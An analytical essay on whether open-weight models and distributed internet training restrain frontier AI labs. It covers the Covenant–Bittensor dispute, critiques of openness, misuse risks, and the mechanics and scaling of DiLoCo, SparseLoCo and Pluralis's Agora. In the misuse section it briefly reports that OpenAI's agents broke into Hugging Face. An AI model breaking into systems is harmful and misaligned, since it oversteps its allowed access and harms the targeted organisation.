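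Existing networks are much less independent than this, because each still has people in charge. Contributors to the Pluralis-8B run had to go through the Authorizer, a service Pluralis operated. Avraham and colleagues explain that it could check a machine's memory and connection speed, reject modified versions of the software, and choose which slice the machine would hold. It issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could expel a contributor by not renewing them.

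Each slice had several copies, and only Pluralis's own machines averaged the copies' weights to keep them in sync. Together, those machines therefore held every slice. The paper claims that no single party ever had the complete model, but Pluralis could have assembled it.

In the Covenant-72B run, a validator scored participants' updates and chose which would count in each round, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. Clark describes about 20 participants, each running eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, so the run was open mainly to people with expensive equipment. Nous Research coordinates Psyche through smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, and says there is "no human intermediary". The company still chooses which models to train and what data to use.

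Covenant AI had trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in a token called TAO. Bittensor has many subnets, each with an owner, a task and its own token, and it divides newly created tokens, or emissions, among them. On April 9, 2026, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving and called Bittensor's supposedly shared governance "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his claim that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, effectively controlled the network. Dare accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, removing Covenant's power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure without consultation, and timing token sales to pressure the company.

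Steeves answered the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this affected emissions just as anyone's sales would. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He didn't answer the accusation that he controlled the three-person group in charge of network upgrades.

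Both men had money at stake. *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), from TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the Bittensor community, reports that TAO fell 15% in two hours and that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, around the time of the announcement. It's unclear from the public evidence whether Steeves meant to punish Covenant. But in his defense, he concedes that a large token holder can affect a subnet's income just by selling, without special privileges.

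Bittensor's documentation supports part of Dare's complaint. According to *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control software upgrades and other privileged changes, and token holders have no on-chain vote. The December 2024 version described a senate of leading delegates, a majority of whom had to approve each proposal. Neither version shows that Steeves personally controls the keys. *Governance Plan*, which Learn Bittensor updated in August 2026, describes new bodies that would review the keyholders' decisions, but Bittensor had not yet put them into operation.

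Bittensor's *v431 upgrade* changed the rules on who owns a subnet. People who lock up a subnet's tokens now gradually build a claim to own it, and can challenge the existing owner. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) explains that a later upgrade accidentally made takeovers cheaper, so in August the developers raised the cost again and set an 18% threshold that an account must meet alone. The rules let investors remove a bad owner, but also allow a rich outsider to buy control.

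Covenant had published the weights of Covenant-72B, so anyone who had downloaded them still had the model after the company left Bittensor. If Covenant had used Pluralis's design, the model would have existed only on the network that Dare and Steeves were fighting over.

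## The case that neither checks the frontier labs

Supporters of open weights and of distributed training disagree about how to spread AI models, but both assume that spreading models also spreads power. Critics object for several independent reasons. Some think the labs' power comes from chips, data and customers, which people don't get by downloading a model. Others think that a model several months behind the best can't restrain the company that has the best. Still others accept that free models would weaken the labs, but think the danger of misuse outweighs that benefit.

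### Chips, data and customers

The best-known critique of openness is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West published in Nature in 2024. They argue that even the most open AI systems don't, on their own, create democratic access or meaningful competition. A handful of companies own the computing needed to build large models and serve them to many users. These companies also have economies of scale, control the software that gets the most out of the chips, and rent access to everyone else. Data is another obstacle, because although anyone can download Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, turning it into good training text takes a lot of skilled work. Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) quotes the main claims from an earlier version of the Nature paper.

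Someone who downloads a model gets the finished product but not the means to make another. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which builds on the Nature paper, concludes that releasing a model for download spreads the model but not "the capacity to produce or contest it".

The ownership figures support the critics. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share grew even though good open-weight models appeared throughout that period. Even the developer of a leading open model can run out of chips. Scientific American reported, for example, that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3.

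Cheap models may even help the largest companies. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) points out that when Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17% on news of DeepSeek's cheap model, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. If models cost little, the profit goes to whoever owns the data centers and the products people already use. Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and a startup can't get that audience by downloading an open model. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but Long's comparison with Standard Oil leads to much the same conclusion.

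This argument applies better to big technology companies than to frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, which can also earn money from DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek takes customers from OpenAI and makes Amazon richer, open weights have restrained a frontier lab without reducing the concentration of wealth. The distinction between labs and big technology companies is harder to apply to Google, which is a lab, a cloud company and a distributor.

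Some chips are also still available. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The 29% that the five giants don't own comes to nearly 6 million, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. Some of the 6 million belongs to xAI itself, and much of the rest is already in use for other work, so this is an upper limit on what a distributed network could use.

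*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* separately argues that networks distribute the work but not the power when they pool computing and then keep the resulting weights private. Pluralis would at least give its contributors shares in the model. The paper's preferred example is BLOOM, a model trained with shared computing whose weights are public.

In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program that lets people avoid the cloud by running language models on their own computers. They classified 7,681 accepted changes to its code by who wrote them and which part of the program they affected. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the earliest months and about 30% by 2026. Nvidia's share of the work on Vulkan, the program's main vendor-neutral route to graphics chips, rose from almost nothing to about half, and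 one of Nvidia's additions supports a feature that only its own chips have. In February 2026 the core team became employees of Hugging Face, whose website is also where most users find their models.

Lee and colleagues grant that open models bring real competition, but argue that hardware companies and Hugging Face now influence which models are easy to find and run. Their evidence is a count of code changes, which measures work rather than control. The program supports 17 kinds of hardware, and its license lets anyone copy the code and continue without Hugging Face. A company that only sets the defaults has much less power than one that can close a customer's account.

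*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of open models from Hugging Face and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost their early dominance to Chinese companies, online communities and unaffiliated developers. The Nature paper's argument that "open" systems are really closed has held up better, since models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

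Open Future accepted most of the critique in 2023 but concluded that, while openness can't democratize AI alone, any alternative to the big companies' AI will also have to be open. This seems right, and it makes open weights one part of a counterweight.

### The value of being ahead

A lab that is only slightly ahead can still keep the best-paid work. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision). He would pay $2,000 a month for them, and expects people whose work depends on them to keep buying the best instead of settling for good enough. He also expects the labs to delay general sale of their best models, partly to prevent distillation.

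Early figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, fit this view. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled close to 80% of the tokens and took nearly 96% of the revenue, according to research that MIT Sloan describes. A token from a closed model therefore earned about six times as much as one from an open model. Open models have since risen to 69.1% of tokens, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an undated post by the investor Tunguz that gives no matching figure for revenue. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of worldwide spending on running models, and it attracts the customers most willing to switch.

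Revenue buys computing, which helps a lab stay ahead and earn more revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI has been roughly quadrupling its computing each year while the world's total triples. Epoch AI works through what would happen if the top two labs started with 20% of the world's AI computing and kept up that difference. Their share after t years would be

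20% × (4/3)^t

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. As the labs used up the spare capacity, they could keep growing at that rate only if the whole industry built data centers much faster.

Labs could also widen their lead by using their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones before outsiders get access. Suppose this doubled the labs' pace of progress, and open models somehow stayed six months behind. Those six months would then contain twice as much progress as before, so the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in time doesn't. Lambert calls claims that self-improving AI will give closed labs an unassailable lead "overblown", though he does little to show why. Developers of open models can use AI in their research too, but they would need to speed up just as much to keep the lag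 from growing.

Followers may also depend on the company they are supposed to restrain. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that if Chinese labs do distill American models, their open models are largely free-riding on work the closed labs paid for. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, still thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should worry, because if China keeps funding good open models, they can hardly justify their valuations by their apps and servers alone.

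The claim that followers can't restrain leaders is therefore too strong. Once a downloadable model can do a task well enough, customers have less reason to pay a premium for it. The best open models have usually been about four to nine months behind the frontier, according to estimates on the Interconnects podcast, so the premium on any one task may not last long. A lab can still do very well if new and more valuable tasks keep appearing at the frontier.

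### Whether holders can improve a model

Alexander's remark that people with open weights can use a model but not improve it comes from a footnote about OpenAI's early plan to publish everything. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that critics of the plan in 2016 assumed AI would consist of clever algorithms, so anyone who had them could become their own frontier lab. The need for enormous computing power made that fear obsolete.

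Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has tested the remark more thoroughly than most. It built its model Composer 2 from the weights of Kimi K2.5, according to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a mixture of text heavy in code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own editor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports frontier-level scores on public tests of software engineering. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The training plainly improved the model, well beyond changing its tone or correcting a few answers.

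Still, Cursor needed Moonshot to train the base model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* suggests that Cursor didn't mention Kimi at first because that would have meant admitting it couldn't afford its own frontier model. According to a brief item in ChinaTechNews' *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), by June 2026 Cursor was training one from scratch on an xAI cluster, with 10 to 20 times the computing power. So Cursor, which had done about as well as anyone with downloaded weights, turned to a frontier lab's data center when it wanted a better model.

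Smaller companies can get large gains on narrow jobs. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, adapted for law and finance, that scored 66.0% on one professional test, against 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a quarter of the cost per task. On a legal test it scored 40.5% against 18.5%. Noeri sells this service and ran the comparison itself. It also compared a specialized system with general-purpose models, though that may not matter to a customer who only has legal work to do.

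Moonshot's upgrade of its July model, K3, is perhaps the best evidence against Alexander's remark. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability. Everyone who had downloaded K3 had the same starting point, but they didn't have Moonshot's staff, training tasks or computing power. Someone with the weights and enough of these resources can improve a model a great deal, but very few have enough.

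### Misuse

Even if open models did restrain the labs, critics worried about misuse would still object, because releasing them puts dangerous abilities in the hands of criminals. A closed lab can watch for attacks, close accounts and strengthen its filters after a mistake. Nobody can do this for weights on someone else's computer, and that person can train the safeguards away. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the damage. One company can also publish a model as dangerous as one that another company has withheld.

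Artzi concedes that closed models' safeguards are imperfect, but compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. A closed model also has an owner to hold responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company knew whom to turn to. But the incident also complicates the critics' argument, because the attacker was a closed lab's system and an open model helped with the investigation.

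Developers can take precautions before release. Moonshot limited the upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), but anyone with the weights could try to train that ability back in. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says that research it reviewed found no evidence that open models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That finding may become less reassuring as models improve. The piece also argues that restrictions would let the companies asking for them set prices. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that open weights spread power but still calls on developers to weigh each model's marginal risk, the danger its release adds to what people can already do.

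Alexander admits that the ban he expects after a first disaster could come too late for biological weapons. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there may be no small attack first to serve as a warning.

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez reject the choice between a few powerful labs and unrestricted release, but they also explain why open weights alone may not solve the problem. Washington has already restricted closed models that had safeguards, so they doubt that regulators would accept an equally capable open one. Weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave power with the same few labs. An open model might therefore be strong enough to restrain the labs or safe enough for governments to allow, but not both. However, Moonshot released K3 when it was close to the best American models, so it is still possible to release a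 strong open model.

Asawa and Gonzalez propose permanent nonprofit institutions that would do research at the frontier, train independent experts and advise governments. Trusted researchers could examine a lab's weights securely without publishing them, under rules that the lab didn't write. This would make it harder for labs to decide safety questions alone, so dispersing power needn't conflict with safety. The institutions wouldn't provide a replacement model to a customer, such as a hospital, whose account a lab had closed.

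### What the critics would use instead

Those who doubt that open weights or distributed training will check the labs mostly want governments to act on the resources directly. Antitrust law could limit how companies use one monopoly to build another. AI Now Institute notes that a US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegal monopolies in search and search advertising, while Google was building Gemini into its search engine. Lee and colleagues want rules on model compatibility and public money for the software that runs models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) calls for publicly accountable computing, data and models, and Open Future described a petition for a publicly funded, democratically governed European facility that could train large models. A state-owned model wouldn't depend on a company's policies, but a new government might abandon it. Public projects may also struggle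 to keep up with the largest labs, and Konwinski admits that even a well-funded research commons wouldn't match their budgets. Few of these proposals exclude open weights, and AI Now Institute calls meaningful openness a key part of AI in the public interest.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to seven questions of fact:

1. How large a model can people train over the internet? Long's case needs networks that come close to the frontier, and today's are far from it.
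2. How much capability has each route actually put into other hands? A high score on an index matters less than whether a model can do the jobs people now buy from the labs.
3. Do downloaded models make frontier labs charge less, or do they mostly serve customers the labs didn't want?
4. How far can holders improve a model without its trainer? Composer 2 is encouraging, but Cursor's move to xAI's cluster suggests a limit.
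5. Will companies keep releasing weights? Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports many of the current releases, and a government can change its policy.
6. Is open-source software a good precedent? Programmers can donate their time, as Artzi points out, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy.
7. What happens if governments restrict open release? Distributed training might then be the only way to keep producing open models, or governments might find its organizers as easy to stop as any company.

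## How training over the internet works and how large it has become

Covenant-72B, the largest of the distributed runs described here, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the total for Grok 4 and less than a quarter of what one university used for its largest K2-Horizon model. Getting enough chips is now a harder problem than slow connections, which used to look like the main obstacle. Engineers have found good ways to work around slow connections in pretraining, and reinforcement learning needs fast links even less.

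### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to train on several machines is data parallelism. Each machine has a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. It computes how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions, and this list of changes is called the gradient. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same average, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this at every step of training, which can mean hundreds of thousands of times in a large run.

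The gradient contains one number for each weight. At 32 bits per number, a 72-billion-parameter model has a gradient of 288 gigabytes, and uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take almost six hours for a single step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that exchanging the gradients for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Machines on that connection could synchronize within ten minutes only if the model had at most 600 million parameters.

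The machines can instead divide the model's layers among themselves, as in Protocol Learning, with a correction signal passing back through the machines after each pass. This is called pipeline parallelism, and it creates a different communication problem. In Pluralis-8B, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of intermediate results at every boundary between machines, according to Avraham and colleagues. A 200-megabit-per-second connection needs more than three seconds to send that, while a typical contributor's chip needed about 0.28 seconds for its share of the computation. Without compression, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

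### Synchronizing less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced the best-known remedy, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Every machine starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own text for many steps, called inner steps. The machines then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update the shared model, which is called an outer step. The next round starts from the updated weights.

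With 500 inner steps per round, the machines exchange data 500 times less often. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments found only a small loss in quality at that setting. Some loss is unavoidable, though, because each copy drifts toward its own share of the data while training alone, and averaging the copies doesn't quite reproduce the result of joint training.

The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one machine to eight costs about as much quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends this to 10,000 participants by assuming that every further eightfold increase costs the same again. Since 10,000 is about 8 to the power of 4.43, the penalty would be

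1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

so the network would need six times the compute of a data center to reach the same result. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with anything like 10,000 participants, so the sixfold figure is a guess, but it suggests that a large crowd of small contributors is the worst case for this method.

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in 2024. Up to 14 participants, each approved by the organizers, contributed eight H100 chips apiece. Each participant trained separately for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then they all spent 8.3 minutes synchronizing. The chips spent about 82% of the time training. To reduce the data exchanged, the system sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32.

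A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, synchronizes different parts of the model at different times, so the chips can keep training while they exchange updates. It also sends the updates as 4-bit numbers. Together, these changes reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

### Sending less each time

Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, keeps DiLoCo's rounds and compresses what the machines send at the end of each one. Most of the changes in a round are small, so each machine sends only the largest and saves the rest for later. Lidin and colleagues give the procedure as a set of equations, which look like this in slightly simplified notation:

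Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ − Sᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of all the Sᵣ)

Here θ is the shared model at the start of the round and θᵣ is machine r's version after its solo training, so Δᵣ is the change from that training. The term eᵣ is a running store of changes the machine has not yet sent. In the second line, the machine adds this store to its new changes, picks the k largest numbers (Top-k), and rounds them to a few bits each (Q). It sends the result, Sᵣ. The third line puts everything left over, including the rounding errors, back into the store. In the last line, every machine averages the messages from all participants and takes a step of size α.

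The store makes such heavy compression tolerable. Suppose training keeps pushing one weight by 0.3 per round, but only changes above 1 are large enough to send. Without the store, that weight would never move. With β at 0.95, the value Covenant used, the accumulated change is 0.30 in the first round, 0.59 in the second, 0.86 in the third and 1.11 in the fourth, when the machine sends it.

For Covenant-72B, SparseLoCo divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each. A change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places. The cost per parameter was therefore

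64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits

instead of 32, a 146-fold saving. Most of the message consisted of positions. A cleverer code could have cut those 12 bits to about 7.4, but the team found that the encoding took too much work to be worthwhile.

At 0.22 bits per parameter, each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round for the 72-billion-parameter model, compared with 288 gigabytes for the full gradient. Participants also synchronized only once every 30 steps, which reduced uploads by another factor of 30. Together, these changes meant each participant uploaded about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism.

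### Covenant-72B

Compression reduces the traffic but not the memory each participant needs. With SparseLoCo, as with DiLoCo, every participant, or peer, must hold the whole model, and training takes far more memory than running it because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every weight. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 terabytes, which is why each peer needed its eight B200 chips. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the peers as anonymous miners on home internet connections, but very few people have a machine like that at home. Renting one costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*.

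Each peer uploaded its changes to storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and downloaded the other peers' changes from there, rather than connecting to them directly. This made it easier to cope with slow or unreliable peers, but it also made the run dependent on a single cloud provider.

The validator used a system called Gauntlet to choose which updates would count. Gauntlet measured how well the model predicted a small sample of text, applied one peer's update, and measured again. If the predictions improved, the peer got a good score. Gauntlet also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that peer with the improvement on other text. If the update helped more on the other text, the peer had probably copied someone else's work and received a negative score. Checking every peer fully in every round would have been slow, so Gauntlet tested a few at a time and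 kept long-term ratings like those used in chess. It also scaled each update relative to the median size so that no peer could dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates were used, out of a maximum of 20. At least 70 peers took part over the run. Participation fell short at times, and the team had to extend its training schedule to reach the planned number of tokens.

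Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They also report that no peer's connection exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because each peer in a full round had to download 19 updates of 2 gigabytes each, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were really in megabytes, making the connections eight times faster. At the reported speeds, the chips would have been idle for at least a third of the time. The run would still have been feasible, but the 94.5% probably describes peers with very good connections.

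Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 11.8 million tokens in a 30-step round. Twenty peers together therefore performed about 10²⁰ operations per 21-minute round, or 8 × 10¹⁶ per second.

The resulting model was respectable for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2 Diamond, an earlier 65-billion-parameter relative of K2-Horizon. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3% and K2 Diamond's 82.9%. Llama 2 had trained on almost twice as many tokens, so Covenant's method clearly didn't seriously harm the model's performance.

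The comparison is less impressive than it looks because Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Covenant was trained on better-filtered text that became available later. Covenant's fine-tuned chat version scored 63.9% on a set of grade-school math problems, while K2's scored 79.0%. Import AI judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

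### Splitting the model across machines

Each machine in a Pluralis run holds only one slice of the model, so contributors can take part with a single graphics card. Pluralis's system, Agora, has to shrink the 671 megabits of data that cross each boundary between slices so that they can work together over the internet.

It does this by restricting what the layers can produce. Describing where a coin is in a room takes three numbers, but if everyone knows that the coin is on a particular tabletop, two are enough. Between layers, Pluralis-8B represents each token with 5,120 numbers. Agora builds the weights so that, apart from a part both machines already know, these numbers always lie on a kind of shared tabletop with only about 51 dimensions. Each matrix that writes a layer's output has the form

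W = Z × Uᵀ

where U describes the tabletop and is the same for every layer, while Z is the part that training changes. A machine sends 51 coordinates per token, and the next uses U to recover all 5,120 numbers exactly. The signal shrinks a hundredfold, to under 7 megabits, which a 200-megabit connection carries in about 0.03 seconds.

No information is lost in transit, but the model is more restricted than an ordinary one of the same shape, with 8.6 billion parameters instead of about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues tested this restriction on smaller models and found no harm to learning.

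The copies of each slice drift apart, as in DiLoCo. Every 20 steps, Agora averages 5% of their weights, working through the slice in order, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. The machines keep training during the exchange. When the average arrives, each machine adds the correction to its current weights instead of overwriting them, so it keeps what it learned in the meantime.

Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. The run admitted only about 60 machines at once, so the 330 contributor machines took turns, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total. When a large group left together around step 40,000, the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. For each unit of chip capacity, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model.

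Avraham and colleagues found that Pluralis-8B's error during training was only slightly higher than that of a reference run on a reliable data center cluster. But the reference run used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and not the effect of Agora's shortcuts. It also covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. Pluralis had set its training schedule for 154,900 steps, so Pluralis-8B is better evidence about the system than about what a finished model would be like.

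People were more willing to contribute than Covenant's experience might suggest. Of 612 clients that tried to join, 404 never got in, nearly always because the run was full. But many contributors may not have been hobbyists. The median contributor machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, far more than a gaming PC, which suggests that people were renting servers or lending professional ones.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It alone ran the first and last slices, which accounted for 30% of the network's capacity, and it kept four more machines on each of the five middle slices. If those machines were the same kind as the others, Pluralis supplied a little over half of the total capacity.

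The case for Agora at larger scale is that the bandwidth problem gets easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between slices but quadruples the computing inside each one, so the machines have more time to send each bit. But if a larger model needs more slices, each piece of text must make more trips across the internet, and coordinating the extra machines gets harder. Pluralis also chose not to add machines to its slowest slice, because more copies of that slice would have drifted further apart.

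A more radical approach would remove most of the signals between slices. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each block of layers its own training target so that the blocks can learn separately. On a small text benchmark, their model had an error of 1.36, against about 1.32 for ordinary training. The best result came from a single computer, and a test across public internet addresses lowered the error only to 1.81, so it's much too early to count on this approach.

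### How large the runs have been

The standard 6 × N × D estimate puts the runs on a common scale. The Pluralis figure is the team's own measurement.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4's run was | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 | Approved participants |
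| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 | Anyone with a suitable graphics card, if there was room |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 | Nobody outside the project |

More training compute does not always produce a better model. Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with a method called DeMo, which also sends the larger changes first and saves up the smaller ones. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored worse on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran on both. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Consilience scored 24.2% and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Covenant AI was testing its rivals' models, but its own model scored 67.1%, and the choice of test can't explain a gap that large.

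Parameter counts can mislead even more. Macrocosmos, another company that works on Bittensor, calls Orion-100B the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet, and it has more parameters than Covenant-72B. But Orion processed only 1.1 billion tokens in about two days, a thousandth of Covenant's total, before the company stopped it to save money. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed about four years to process as much text as Covenant did. It ran on 48 rented A100 chips in five American data centers, so it tested splitting a very large model across distant machines without the problems of relying on strangers.

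Cruz, who wrote the Orion report, points out that far more people could afford to join a run like Orion's, because a machine for one slice of the model cost $1.25 an hour, against about $50 for a Covenant peer. He also argues that distributed training is becoming the cheaper option. A complete copy of Orion's model, spread over 16 chips, cost about $20 an hour, but those chips are older and slower. Based on the two projects' reported speeds, a dollar bought about the same amount of training in each.

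Developers have also announced larger systems. 0G says DiLoCoX, a method it promotes, works with 107 billion parameters, though in its own comparison it presents DiLoCoX as a framework and Covenant-72B as a model that people can download. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, other participants restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from the published code. According to BlockEden.xyz, the group that took over the training subnet, now called Teutonic, planned a trillion-parameter run for May 2026.

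The restart is good evidence that a network can outlive its organizers. The planned size is harder to take seriously without knowing how many tokens Teutonic meant to use. At the speed of Covenant's twenty peers, a trillion-parameter model that used all its weights on every token would take 2.6 years to train on 1.1 trillion tokens. If each participant had to hold the whole model, as in Covenant's run, each would need roughly 90 B200s. A mixture of experts would reduce the computation, and splitting the model across participants would reduce the memory each one needs, but either would be a considerable change from the design that worked at 72 billion parameters.

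### Whether distributed runs can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI set out the most careful forecast of how far this could go. It found that the largest distributed runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. They had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year. The time to close a gap of size G is then

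t = ln(G) / ln(20/5)

which gives 5.0 years for a gap of 1,000. Epoch AI says five and a half years, which implies a gap of about 2,000. The difference hardly matters, because even a gap of 10,000 would take only 6.6 years.

The result depends much more on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of distributed runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.0 |
| 14 times | 6.7 |
| 10 times | 10 |
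| 5 times | Never |

There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 20-fold growth a year. Growth of 600,000-fold equals 20-fold a year over about four and a half years, but only 14-fold over a full five. It also started from tiny experiments, which are easy to scale up. More recently, the record grew eightfold in the fifteen months between INTELLECT-1, described in a December 2024 report, and Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single well-funded project could change the rate, but these runs give little support for a forecast that distributed training will catch up.

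The supply of chips is another factor. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant's network delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. The batch sizes in Covenant's report imply about a tenth of that speed, which would be nearly 4,000 times less than a frontier data center. The analysis looks at two precedents for how much larger such networks might get.

One is Folding@home, whose peak Epoch AI puts at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, twice the figure Long used. A hundred days at that rate would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and over 40 times that used for Covenant-72B, but only a twenty-fifth of that used for Grok 4. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that every volunteer's machine could train a language model at full speed around the clock.

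The other is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Spent on AI chips, that sum would pay for roughly a one-gigawatt data center, which could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is six times the compute used to train Grok 4, and it would have been a frontier run when the analysis came out.

Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that distributed runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, which would let the current pace continue for another three to six years. But at the current pace of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Distributed training would therefore reach its limit sooner than Epoch AI estimates, and well before the five years it needs to catch up.

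By the time the two trends would meet, after five years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 500 times what the Bitcoin-sized network could manage. Better chips would help both sides. Frontier growth may also slow, since spending can't keep multiplying forever, and that might be the more realistic way for the gap to close. Still, distributed training would need to attract far more money than Bitcoin mining has, within a few years.

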